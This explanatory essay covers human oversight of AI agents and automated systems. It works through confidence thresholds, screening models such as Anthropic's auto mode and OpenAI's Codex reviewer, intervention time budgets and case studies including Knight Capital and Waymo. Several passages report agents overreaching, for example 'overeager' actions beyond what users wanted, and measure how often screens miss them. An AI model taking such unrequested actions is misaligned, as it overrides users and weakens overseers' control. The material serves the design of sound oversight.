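Other people write rules that decide almost no cases. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of supervising an AI assistant, with 113 participants who didn't work in software. Each participant supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on actions a model had flagged. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

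| How participants supervised | Requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 60% |
| Decided on what a model flagged | 10 | 54% |
| Wrote rules first | 11 | 40% |

The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions until the action came up. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. The flagging model sent all seven overreaching actions to a person, but people approved 46 per cent of them. The right cases can therefore reach a person and nearly half the errors can still go through.

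Yan worked alone and without institutional backing, and the participants had nothing real at stake. Some late recruits could join only the rule-writing group, which weakens the comparison. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rule-writing group's result was statistically different from that of the group that approved everything, but not from the flagging model's.

### Deriving a confidence threshold

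An agent that can estimate its own chance of being right could escalate only the cases it is unsure of. The retailer then has to decide how unsure is unsure enough, and it can calculate this from four quantities:

- c is the agent's confidence that a refund is right. For now, suppose it is perfectly calibrated, matching the agent's actual success rate.
- L is the cost of an error that nobody catches.
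- H is the cost of a review.
- d is the share of errors that the reviewer catches.

If the refund goes ahead without a review, the expected loss is (1 − c)L. If a person reviews it, the retailer pays H and still bears the cost of any error the reviewer misses, which comes to (1 − c)(1 − d)L on average. Review is the cheaper choice when

H + (1 − c)(1 − d)L < (1 − c)L.

Moving the second term to the right-hand side gives H < (1 − c)dL. The retailer should therefore escalate when

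c < 1 − H/(dL).

Suppose an uncaught error costs $50, with $40 for the average refund and $10 for staff time to correct it. A review costs $2, which covers 90 seconds of work and an allowance for keeping the customer waiting. If reviewers catch every error, the threshold is 1 − 2/50 = 0.96. If they catch 60 per cent, it is 1 − 2/(0.6 × 50), or about 0.93.

With perfect reviewers, this is a version of a rule the statistician Chow set out in 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the general form, in which a system should hand a case back when the probability that its best answer is right is at most 1 minus the cost of handing it back, where an error costs 1. For the retailer, handing a case back costs 2/50, or 0.04.

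The threshold rises with the size of the refund. If sorting out a mistake still costs $10 and reviewers are perfect, the threshold is 0.90 for a $10 refund and 0.99 for a $190 one. A single threshold for all refunds would send too many small ones to staff and too few large ones.

Worse reviewers should receive fewer cases, because a review is worth paying for only if it is likely enough to catch an error. At the 13.6 per cent catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the threshold for the $50 error falls to about 0.71. At the 5 per cent rate after 50 requests, it falls to 0.20, and below 4 per cent no review would be worth its cost. The formula also leaves out good refunds that reviewers wrongly reject, and counting them would lower the threshold further. The retailer might do better to improve the reviews than to accept such a threshold. A shorter queue could help, because the catch rate, d, may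 rise when people have fewer cases to read.

### When the confidence is wrong

The formula works only if the agent's reported confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose the agent reports 98 per cent confidence in every refund but gets only 90 per cent right. With a threshold of 0.96, it escalates nothing and makes 200 errors a day, which cost $10,000. Reviewers who caught every error could have checked all 2,000 refunds for $4,000. An underconfident agent wastes money on unnecessary reviews. If it reports 90 per cent confidence but is right 99 per cent of the time, staff spend $4,000 a day checking every refund to prevent 20 errors that would have cost $1,000.

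Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes as impossible to know in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), the rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly wrong. Small errors often do no harm, though, because the decision depends only on whether the true probability is above or below the threshold, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. At a threshold of 96 per cent, an agent that reports 99.9 per cent when it should report 98 will still make the right choice.

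The retailer can use chats that staff have graded to correct poor calibration. If the agent was right on 90 per cent of the refunds where it reported 98 per cent confidence, the retailer can treat a reported 98 per cent as 90 per cent until the agent or its work changes.

Poor discrimination between right and wrong answers is harder to correct. Suppose two agents each handle 2,000 refunds a day, get 95 per cent of them right, and are perfectly calibrated. One reports 95 per cent confidence every time. If the retailer sends every refund below 96 per cent confidence to a person, all 2,000 are reviewed, at a cost of $4,000 a day. If the threshold is 93 per cent, none are reviewed, and the agent's 100 errors cost $5,000. The other agent reports 99 per cent confidence for 1,800 refunds and 59 per cent for the other 200. The retailer can send only those 200 to a person, for $400. If the reviewer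 catches every error in them, the 18 errors left among the other 1,800 refunds cost $900, for a total of $1,300.

In the Princeton tests, even GPT-5.5's confidence was only a fair guide to which airline tasks it had failed. Yan found the same weakness in a model that labelled software tools by what they could do, such as spend money or delete files. When Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, the model's labels let through 14 per cent of the tools that the ban should have stopped. Sending labels with confidence below 0.6 to a person reduced that share only to 11 per cent and raised the share of needless requests from 4 to 7 per cent. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the threshold, because the model was confident in most of its mistakes.

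Some agents ask for help without any numerical threshold. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model can recognize some of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent with an outdated returns policy would have issued the 200 forbidden refunds a day with full confidence and without asking, because each one was correct according to its document.

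### Screening by a second model

Auto mode, which Anthropic developed to replace most of Claude Code's permission requests, uses a second model to check actions before they run. It divides actions into three tiers:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check, as do those covered by a user's own narrow rules.
- Changes to files inside the project also go ahead, because programmers can review and undo them.
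- Everything else goes to the screening model, including most commands and any use of outside services.

The screening has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case in the second stage before deciding. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a plausible excuse from the agent can't affect the decision.

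After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A person takes over after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available, the session ends.

Anthropic tested the screen on 10,000 actions from its employees' own sessions. The quick stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless actions, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4 per cent. Anthropic also tested the screen on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went further than the user wanted. Adding the second stage raised the share of these that the screen missed from 6.6 per cent to 17 per cent, or about nine actions.

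With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic also found these cases because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out actions that nobody noticed. A model might find those harder to recognise too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a customer who writes "please sort out my order" wants a new delivery date, an agent that cancels and refunds the order has gone too far. To catch this, the screening model has to work out what the customer meant, which is harder than recognising that a cancellation is drastic.

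A screen can also pass an action that the user requested but that has an unwanted side effect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a method in which software first runs the command in an isolated copy of the system, then gives the screening model a short report of what changed. This adds about half a second to each command that goes ahead. A shop could similarly calculate what a customer's balance and order status would be after a proposed refund and give the result to the screen.

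In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. These results are good evidence that auto mode is safer than inattentive approval, but they don't show that it is safer than a careful expert. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

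Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in the terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

OpenAI built a similar screen for Codex. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where its actions can do little damage, and a separate agent reviews any request to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, a person would have had to decide all 720. In a test, the reviewing agent refused 90.3 per cent of overeager actions, but the cases were synthetic, so the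 figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the screen does not guarantee security.

### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous actions are rare, so even an accurate screen can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the same rate at which the retailer allows refunds to go to the wrong account. A screen with auto mode's measured error rates would wrongly stop 0.4 per cent of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40, and would stop 83 per cent of the ten dangerous ones, or about 8. Only one alarm in six would be real, and about two dangerous actions would get through.

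The share of real alarms depends heavily on how common the danger is, although the screen itself stays the same:

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | About 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 40 | 8 | 17% |
| 100 | 40 | 83 | 68% |

In auto mode, the agent usually retries once after a false alarm, and nobody has to read the alarm. A retailer that sent every alarm to staff would have 48 to read per 10,000 refunds, which would take 72 minutes at 90 seconds each. If it used only the quick stage, staff would have about 850 false alarms and 9 true ones to read, which would take more than 21 hours.

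The quick stage catches about one more dangerous action in every 10,000, but the person reading the alarms has to recognise it among hundreds of harmless ones. If the longer queue made that person 11 per cent less likely to recognise a real problem, the gain would disappear. That seems likely, given how quickly Anthropic's testers stopped noticing dangerous commands.

The same arithmetic makes a low number of alarms hard to interpret. OpenAI's screen refused seven actions in 10,000, but Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many of the seven would have caused harm, or how many of the 713 approved actions caused harm.

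### Combining the methods

Meta combines rules, a risk threshold and a screening model to decide which changes to its software need a human reviewer. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that each developer was producing 51 per cent more changes a month than a year earlier, mostly because of AI agents, and that a falling share of changes got a review within 24 hours.

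Fixed rules first exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial reporting law, from automatic review. A statistical model then ranks the remaining changes by their risk of causing an incident. Changes by people normally qualify only if they are among the safest 5 per cent, while changes by some AI tools with good records can qualify if they are among the safest 50 per cent. Finally, a language model reads the change and must report confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and find no sign of risk. Anything that fails a step goes to a person. An AI tool loses its eligibility if its changes have caused an incident in the past 60 days.

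By the time of the study, the system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and accepted more than 331,000 into Meta's code. When Meta loosened one risk threshold from the safest 25 per cent to the safest 50 per cent, the approval rate rose to about 60 per cent. Changes that went through the system caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reversed them a third as often. These results suggest that the selection works, but they aren't evidence that automated review is better than human review, since Meta selected these changes for their low risk and they might have done just as well with human reviewers. One danger is that a percentile threshold controls how many changes qualify rather than how risky they are. If the ranking is always relative to current changes, the safest half will still qualify even when every change becomes riskier.

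The retailer can combine the methods in the same order. Suppose that on a typical day 40 refunds exceed $200, another 200 fall below the confidence threshold, and the screen stops ten of the rest. That makes 250 reviews, or a little over six hours of work, so one reviewer can do work that would have needed seven. Each week, a supervisor adds a few refunds with known faults to the queue and counts how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 60 per cent, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.93 for an average refund. If the share falls to 30 per cent, the threshold should fall to 0.87. Raising the threshold in response to missed errors would lengthen the queue and could make the reviewer miss even more.

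## Intervening before the harm is done

A reviewer can correctly identify a bad refund and still be too late to stop it. Staff can cancel a refund only during the 10 minutes before it reaches the card. If a reviewer takes 12 minutes to open an alert about a refund to the wrong account, they can only apologise to the customer and try to recover the money from whoever received it.

### The time budget as an inequality

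An intervention is timely if all its stages fit into the time budget:

time to detect + alert + understand + decide + act < time to harm.

The alert stage ends when someone who can act has seen the warning, so it includes any time the warning waits in a queue. The time to harm ends at the last moment when the action would still work. For a car, that moment comes well before the crash, because braking takes time.

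The figures below are assumptions for three systems that work at very different speeds.

| Stage | Self-driving car, load on the road | Refund to the wrong account | Agent deleting valid records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 0.2 seconds | 5 seconds | 1 minute |
| Alert | 1 second | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Understand | 2 seconds | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Decide | 0.5 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 minute |
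| Act | 0.8 seconds | 10 seconds | 1 minute |
| Total | 4.5 seconds | 5 minutes 35 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Time to harm | 3.3 seconds | 10 minutes | 0.02 seconds for the first record |

An automated car travelling at 130 km/h detects a fallen load 250 metres ahead. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 130 metres to stop, so it has to start braking within the next 120 metres, which it covers in 3.3 seconds. A person in the driver's seat who is reading e-mail will probably not react in time, so the car has to brake by itself.

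The refund leaves more than four minutes to spare, but most of the total time is spent waiting in the queue. Halving that wait would save the retailer two minutes, compared with 30 seconds if the reviewer read twice as fast.

The third system is an agent that should merge duplicate customer records but starts deleting valid ones, at 50 a second. Nobody can step in soon enough to save the first record, and after ten minutes the agent has deleted 30,000. For a failure like this, the retailer has to decide how much harm it can accept and work out how quickly the agent would cause it. If it can accept the loss of 500 records, it has ten seconds to stop the agent, which is too short for a person. A program could instead block any job after 500 deletions until someone approves the rest.

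Staff have much longer to intervene if the database keeps deleted records for 30 days. They can restore the records at any time in that period, provided no other system acts on the missing data first. If a nightly job cancels every order that has no customer record, staff have only until that job runs.

### What each form of intervention needs

People can intervene in six ways, and each depends on something the designers have to build beforehand.

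| Intervention | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Staff change a refund from $400 to $40 | A gap between the agent's decision and its effect |
| Override | Staff refuse a refund that the agent approved | Authority over the agent, and a block on repeat attempts |
| Pause | A supervisor suspends refunds while the agent keeps answering questions | A separate switch for refunds, and somewhere to hold new requests |
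| Stop | The operations team shuts the agent down | A control that works when the agent doesn't respond, and a fallback state |
| Undo | Staff restore deleted records | Reversible actions, and a log of each one |
| Take over | An employee finishes the chat | Free staff who can see what has happened so far |

The authority to intervene is often the easiest of these to provide. A needless one-hour pause would delay about 83 of the retailer's 2,000 daily refunds, while a fault can cost thousands of dollars before a manager answers the phone. The retailer can therefore let anyone on shift pause refunds but require a manager's approval to restart them.

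The stop button for an AI agent that makes payments should cancel the agent's access to the payment system and clear any queued payments. A button that only sends the agent a message asking it to stop is not much use, because the agent may be stuck or may have already queued 50 payments with the bank. Staff should also practise using the button and time themselves. Otherwise they may discover in an emergency that it needs a password known only to an engineer who is away.

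Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can also do harm. If it is stopped after cancelling an order but before paying the refund, the customer has neither the item nor the money. Designers can prevent this by grouping actions that belong together, so that the system either completes the whole group or reverses it.

The fallback state has to suit the task. The refund agent can tell customers that a person will reply by noon and keep their requests in order. The database agent can keep reading records while a lock prevents it from changing any. A suitable fallback is harder to find for a car, because it can't simply switch off at 130 km/h.

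Taking over demands the most of a person. Gaube and colleagues point out that a safe handover requires enough awareness of the situation, and someone who joins in the middle of a long chat starts with none. The agent could supply a short summary, but if it has misread the order number, the summary will probably be wrong too. Staff also need the original messages and tool calls.

### Making more time

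Delaying the effect of a decision gives staff more time to intervene. If the retailer holds each refund for an hour, staff have 70 minutes to cancel a wrong one instead of ten. A supervisor who learned of the outdated returns policy at noon could cancel the eight or so forbidden refunds from the past hour together. But a delay doesn't help if nobody checks the refunds during it, and it inconveniences every customer. To affect fewer customers, the retailer might hold only refunds to accounts that a customer has recently changed.

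Staged rollout slows the harm. Suppose the retailer sends 5 per cent of its chats to a new version of the agent, which makes forbidden refunds as often as the old one did after the returns window changed. The loss is $400 a day instead of $8,000. The fault is also easier to find, because the new version issues only about 100 refunds a day and staff can check them all. But a trial this small can miss rare faults, just as a short test before release can.

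A spending limit works even if no one has noticed a problem. The retailer refunds about $3,300 an hour on average, so it might set a limit of $10,000 an hour to leave room for busy periods. If a fault made the agent pay ten $40 refunds a second, it would reach the limit in 25 seconds. Without the limit, the retailer would lose $240,000 if a person took ten minutes to stop the agent. The limit would not stop the returns-window mistake, which added only about $330 an hour. The retailer still depends on its daily checks to catch slow losses like this.

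### Ten seconds to take over a car

In conditional driving automation, the car drives itself but may signal the person behind the wheel to take over. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how the car must do this. The regulation covers automated lane keeping on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed from 60 km/h to 130 km/h. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

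The car's request is a "transition demand". The car must make it more insistent within four seconds and must clear any film or e-mail from its own display at once. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, bringing itself to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, unless it has a severe fault.

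At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. If it then slows at 4 metres per second squared, the normal maximum for the manoeuvre, it needs another nine seconds and 160 metres. Before a planned event, such as its motorway exit, the car must give the demand early enough to stop before it gets there, which at a steady 130 km/h means at least 520 metres and 19 seconds ahead.

The car must therefore wait at least ten seconds for the driver to respond, but this minimum is not evidence that drivers can take over safely in that time. Someone who has been watching a film might grab the wheel in two seconds but need many more to understand the traffic. The regulation deals with this partly by requiring the car to check that the driver is holding the steering wheel and paying attention before the driver can switch off the system in response to a demand to take over. The car can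 judge attention by whether the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors.

The car also monitors whether the driver is available before it has to hand over control. It must have detected at least two kinds of activity, such as blinking and deliberate movement, in the past 30 seconds. Otherwise, it warns the driver for up to 15 seconds and then issues a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep just after passing the check could go undetected for 30 seconds, then sleep through 15 seconds of warnings and a ten-second demand, so the car would have driven for 55 seconds without an available driver before it began to stop.

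This is acceptable only if the car can drive safely by itself for that long, and the regulation requires it to. Once activated, the system must handle every situation, including its own failures, and brake or swerve if a collision is imminent. Under the regulation, the system therefore handles the emergencies that leave the least time to react, while the person deals with slower problems, such as missing lane markings or bad weather.

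### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had no equivalent of the car's automatic stop. On 1 August 2012 its order router, the program that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges, malfunctioned as the market opened. The router used fixed rules rather than AI, but people had to stop it much as they would have to stop an agent. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million on the shares it ended up with.

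The cause was that a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when Knight installed new code on them over several days, and nobody checked. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers had moved the code that stopped the function based on a count of completed trades. The new code reused an old setting that activated the function, so on 1 August the eighth server began sending orders and didn't stop.

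Knight installed the new code on its servers on different days, but this didn't help because the stock exchange programme that the code served only began on 1 August. All the servers therefore received their first real orders under the programme at the same time.

Knight had a sign of trouble nearly an hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8.01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived.

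Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up when trading opened at 9.30. Their monitoring tool depended on someone watching it, didn't display the limits and fell behind when volumes were high. The shares accumulated in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new shares came from. Knight had no procedure for halting the router or deciding when to disconnect it, and its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

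In one attempted repair, the technicians made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those too. With a working stop control, they could have cut the connection first and looked for the cause after that.

Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account but hadn't connected it to the router. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of almost $2.5 million a second. An automatic block at the limit might have stopped the trading within seconds.

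The SEC already required such blocks. Its market access rule, adopted in 2010, makes brokers keep controls that automatically stop orders before they are sent if they exceed preset limits on capital or credit, exceed limits on price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule, and its chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the loss. The staff had listed the controls and confirmed that they worked, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. An AI company's oversight plan could have the same gap, since a list of working controls doesn't show whether any of them can stop the system in time.

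### When a customer loses patience

Harm in a customer chat can begin long before any money changes hands. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, covering 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent on routine chats while handling the rest themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent. The first two weeks of the month, before the agent started, served as a baseline.

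Only about 6 per cent of chats were routine enough for the agent. On those chats, the supervised agent cut the average duration by about 15 per cent, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back within a week about the same problem rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. An analysis of the same data by the hour instead of the day found a similar rise that was statistically significant, so the agent may have left more problems unresolved.

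The workers with an agent also did slightly better on the chats they handled themselves, which became about 2 per cent shorter and were rated 0.09 points higher. The workers switched away from these chats less often, probably because the agent had taken over some of their other work. Across all chats, average duration fell by 3 per cent, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts.

A worker could take over from the agent at any time. Two algorithms also transferred chats automatically, one when the request went beyond the agent's abilities and the other when the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Wang and colleagues compared chats of each kind with similar ones that people had handled from the start.

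| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm found a technical problem | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm found a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | No clear change |

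Wang and colleagues read the coefficients of a logarithmic model as percentages, so the changes in duration given here differ from their published figures. Their 40.8 per cent for frustrated customers converts to about 50 per cent.

Workers rescued the technical cases, but this took extra time. They did much worse with customers who were already frustrated, and Wang and colleagues attribute this largely to timing. The algorithm tended to detect frustration late in the chat, whereas technical transfers and workers' own interventions came much earlier. After a late transfer, workers also put in less effort. They sent about 8.9 messages, compared with almost ten in the other transferred chats, and were less likely to volunteer an explanation or follow up. Their empathy scores were about the same.

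If the harm is a customer's loss of trust, an alarm triggered by signs of anger goes off after much of the harm is done. The retailer could transfer the chat to a person after the agent's second failed answer, without waiting for the customer to complain.

But the experiment doesn't show that earlier intervention would have saved these chats. Alibaba randomised the workers but not when they stepped in. Wang and colleagues matched chats on the customer's first message, the type of problem and the worker's record, but a customer who grows angry halfway through may have a harder problem than one who started the same way and stayed calm. To isolate the effect of timing, Alibaba would have to choose some chats at random and transfer them early.

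The gap in repeat contacts, about nine percentage points, is stronger evidence than the ratings. Customers rated only 17 per cent of chats, and the comparison for frustrated customers rests on 446 ratings. Ratings fell almost as far when nobody stepped in, even though those customers came back no more often than usual, so many customers may just have disliked the agent's style. The gap in ratings between late transfers and workers' own interventions could also be due to chance.

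Pay may have influenced effort too. Workers earned quality bonuses on chats the agent couldn't handle but were paid for routine chats by volume alone, so a long conversation with an angry customer was a poor use of their time. The agent was a 2024 system that followed scripted procedures, and a current one might frustrate fewer people. Neither point makes an angry customer easier to win back, so the question of when a human should step in remains.

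### How many people to have ready

Earlier transfers mean more transfers, and somebody has to be free to take them. Suppose the refund agent passes 100 chats an hour to staff, about 12 per cent of the total, and each takes six minutes. That is 600 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy ten people completely. Ten people still aren't enough, because chats arrive unevenly. When several come at once, a queue forms, and staff who are always busy never catch up. If chats arrive at random and vary in length around the six-minute average, standard queueing formulas give these waits:

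| Staff on duty | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 10 | Keeps growing |
| 11 | 4 minutes |
| 12 | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| 14 | 16 seconds |

Twelve people therefore cope well on an ordinary day. Then the order database fails, the agent can't look anything up, and transfers triple to 300 an hour. The staff can handle only 120, so the queue grows by 180 an hour. A customer who joins after an hour will wait 90 minutes. If engineers repair the database at that point, transfers return to 100 an hour, but the staff can take only 20 extra customers an hour, so clearing the backlog takes nine hours.

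Urgent cases are at risk much sooner. Staff and software need about a minute and a half to handle a wrong-account alert, so it can wait about eight and a half minutes and still meet the ten-minute deadline. If these alerts join the same queue as everything else, new ones will start to miss that deadline within six minutes of the database failure.

The retailer would need more than 30 people on duty to handle the surge with staff alone, and most would have nothing to do on a normal day. It can solve the most serious part of the problem by moving wrong-account alerts to the front of the queue, which hardly delays other cases because there are only a few such alerts a day. It can also have the agent tell customers about the database failure and offer to write to them later. The 200 extra transfers an hour all have the same cause, so one decision by a supervisor could deal with most of them.

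Queueing formulas usually assume that cases arrive independently. A fault in a shared system breaks that assumption when people are most needed, so a team that staffs for ordinary days will have too few people to handle it.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis ran into this problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and traffic lights went dark at major junctions. The taxis have no driver but can ask remote staff for help.

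Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. The company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may still ask a person to confirm that its choice is safe. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over so that it could return them to their depots in waves.

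The city's account is more serious. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, summarised a March 2026 public hearing at which officials and Waymo discussed the event. More than 1,500 of the cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency crews moved at least two themselves. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for emergency services, and city staff once waited almost an hour.

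Stopping to wait for a person to respond is a sensible fallback for one car at a broken traffic light. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. But when hundreds of cars stopped to wait at once, they blocked the streets. A company therefore has to test a fallback with many systems using it at once, as well as with one.

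It is hard to judge how badly Waymo had understaffed its remote team because the company's account doesn't include the number of requests or how long cars waited for answers. At the hearing, its representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic. More staff would have helped, but if most of the 1,500 cars needed an answer within the same few minutes, no affordable number would have been enough.

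Waymo's main remedy is to make its cars ask remote staff for help less often. It is giving them information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, which in effect replaces thousands of separate decisions with one for the whole fleet. Waymo has also told the city that it now ranks problems by urgency and has given its hotline staff more training. The change to the cars should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. Whether those crossings become more dangerous depends on how often remote staff used to answer "no", and Waymo gives no figure for that.

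## How well human overseers catch errors

A reviewer who opens an alert in time can still approve a bad refund or refuse a good one. Let e be the agent's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of sound refunds that the reviewer wrongly refuses. After the review,

joint error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

The first term covers the errors the reviewer misses, and the second covers the errors the reviewer adds. Suppose the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the agent's errors and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of sound refunds. Over 2,000 refunds, the results would be:

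| Agent's error rate | Errors without review | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors after review | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 80 | 32 | 38 | 70 | 3.5% |
| 2% | 40 | 16 | 39 | 55 | 2.8% |
| 1% | 20 | 8 | 40 | 48 | 2.4% |

When the agent errs at 4 per cent, 50 hours of reviewing a day removes about ten errors. When it errs at 2 per cent, the same work adds about 15. Review lowers the error rate only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f, which means

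e > f/(d + f).

Here the break-even point is 0.02/0.62, or 3.2 per cent. If the reviewer caught only 13.6 per cent of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers caught dangerous commands, the break-even point would rise to about 13 per cent.

The retailer can stay above the break-even point by sending staff only doubtful cases. If 25 of the 250 refunds in the daily queue are wrong, the same reviewer cuts the queue's error rate from 10 per cent to 5.8 per cent. The break-even point also depends on the cost of each kind of error. If a bad refund costs $50 and a wrongly refused one costs $10 to put right, review saves money, before counting wages, whenever the agent errs more than about 0.7 per cent of the time.

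### When the person and the agent make the same mistakes

The catch rate applies only to cases that the agent got wrong, and people may find those cases hard too. Suppose a reviewer working alone would get 5 per cent of 2,000 refunds wrong, or 100, while the agent gets 80 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will get about four of the same refunds wrong. A reviewer who always knew whether to trust the agent would leave only those four errors. If the reviewer would also get half of the agent's 80 cases wrong, 40 errors would remain. A reviewer who ignored the agent entirely would make 100 errors.

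A human reviewer who relies on the same faulty information as the agent, such as an outdated policy document, will miss the errors that information causes. Review is more useful when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't, such as that the returns window changed on Monday.

### Experiments on people working with AI

The largest body of evidence on how well people choose between their own judgment and a machine's comes from experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported the results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone (95 per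 cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

Results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

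Generative AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read new experiments. The October 2026 release covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers. The researchers checked samples of 30 at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

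This is a demanding standard for oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly ambitious aims for an overseer: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving synergy, where person and machine together outperform either alone. An overseer can fall short of synergy and still be useful for taking over in a power cut. The experiments mostly score average performance, so a person who introduces errors in several easy cases but prevents one disaster would look like a poor overseer. The typical experiment in the 2024 analysis gave each participant about 30 cases, far too few to show how people handle a failure that occurs once in a thousand cases.

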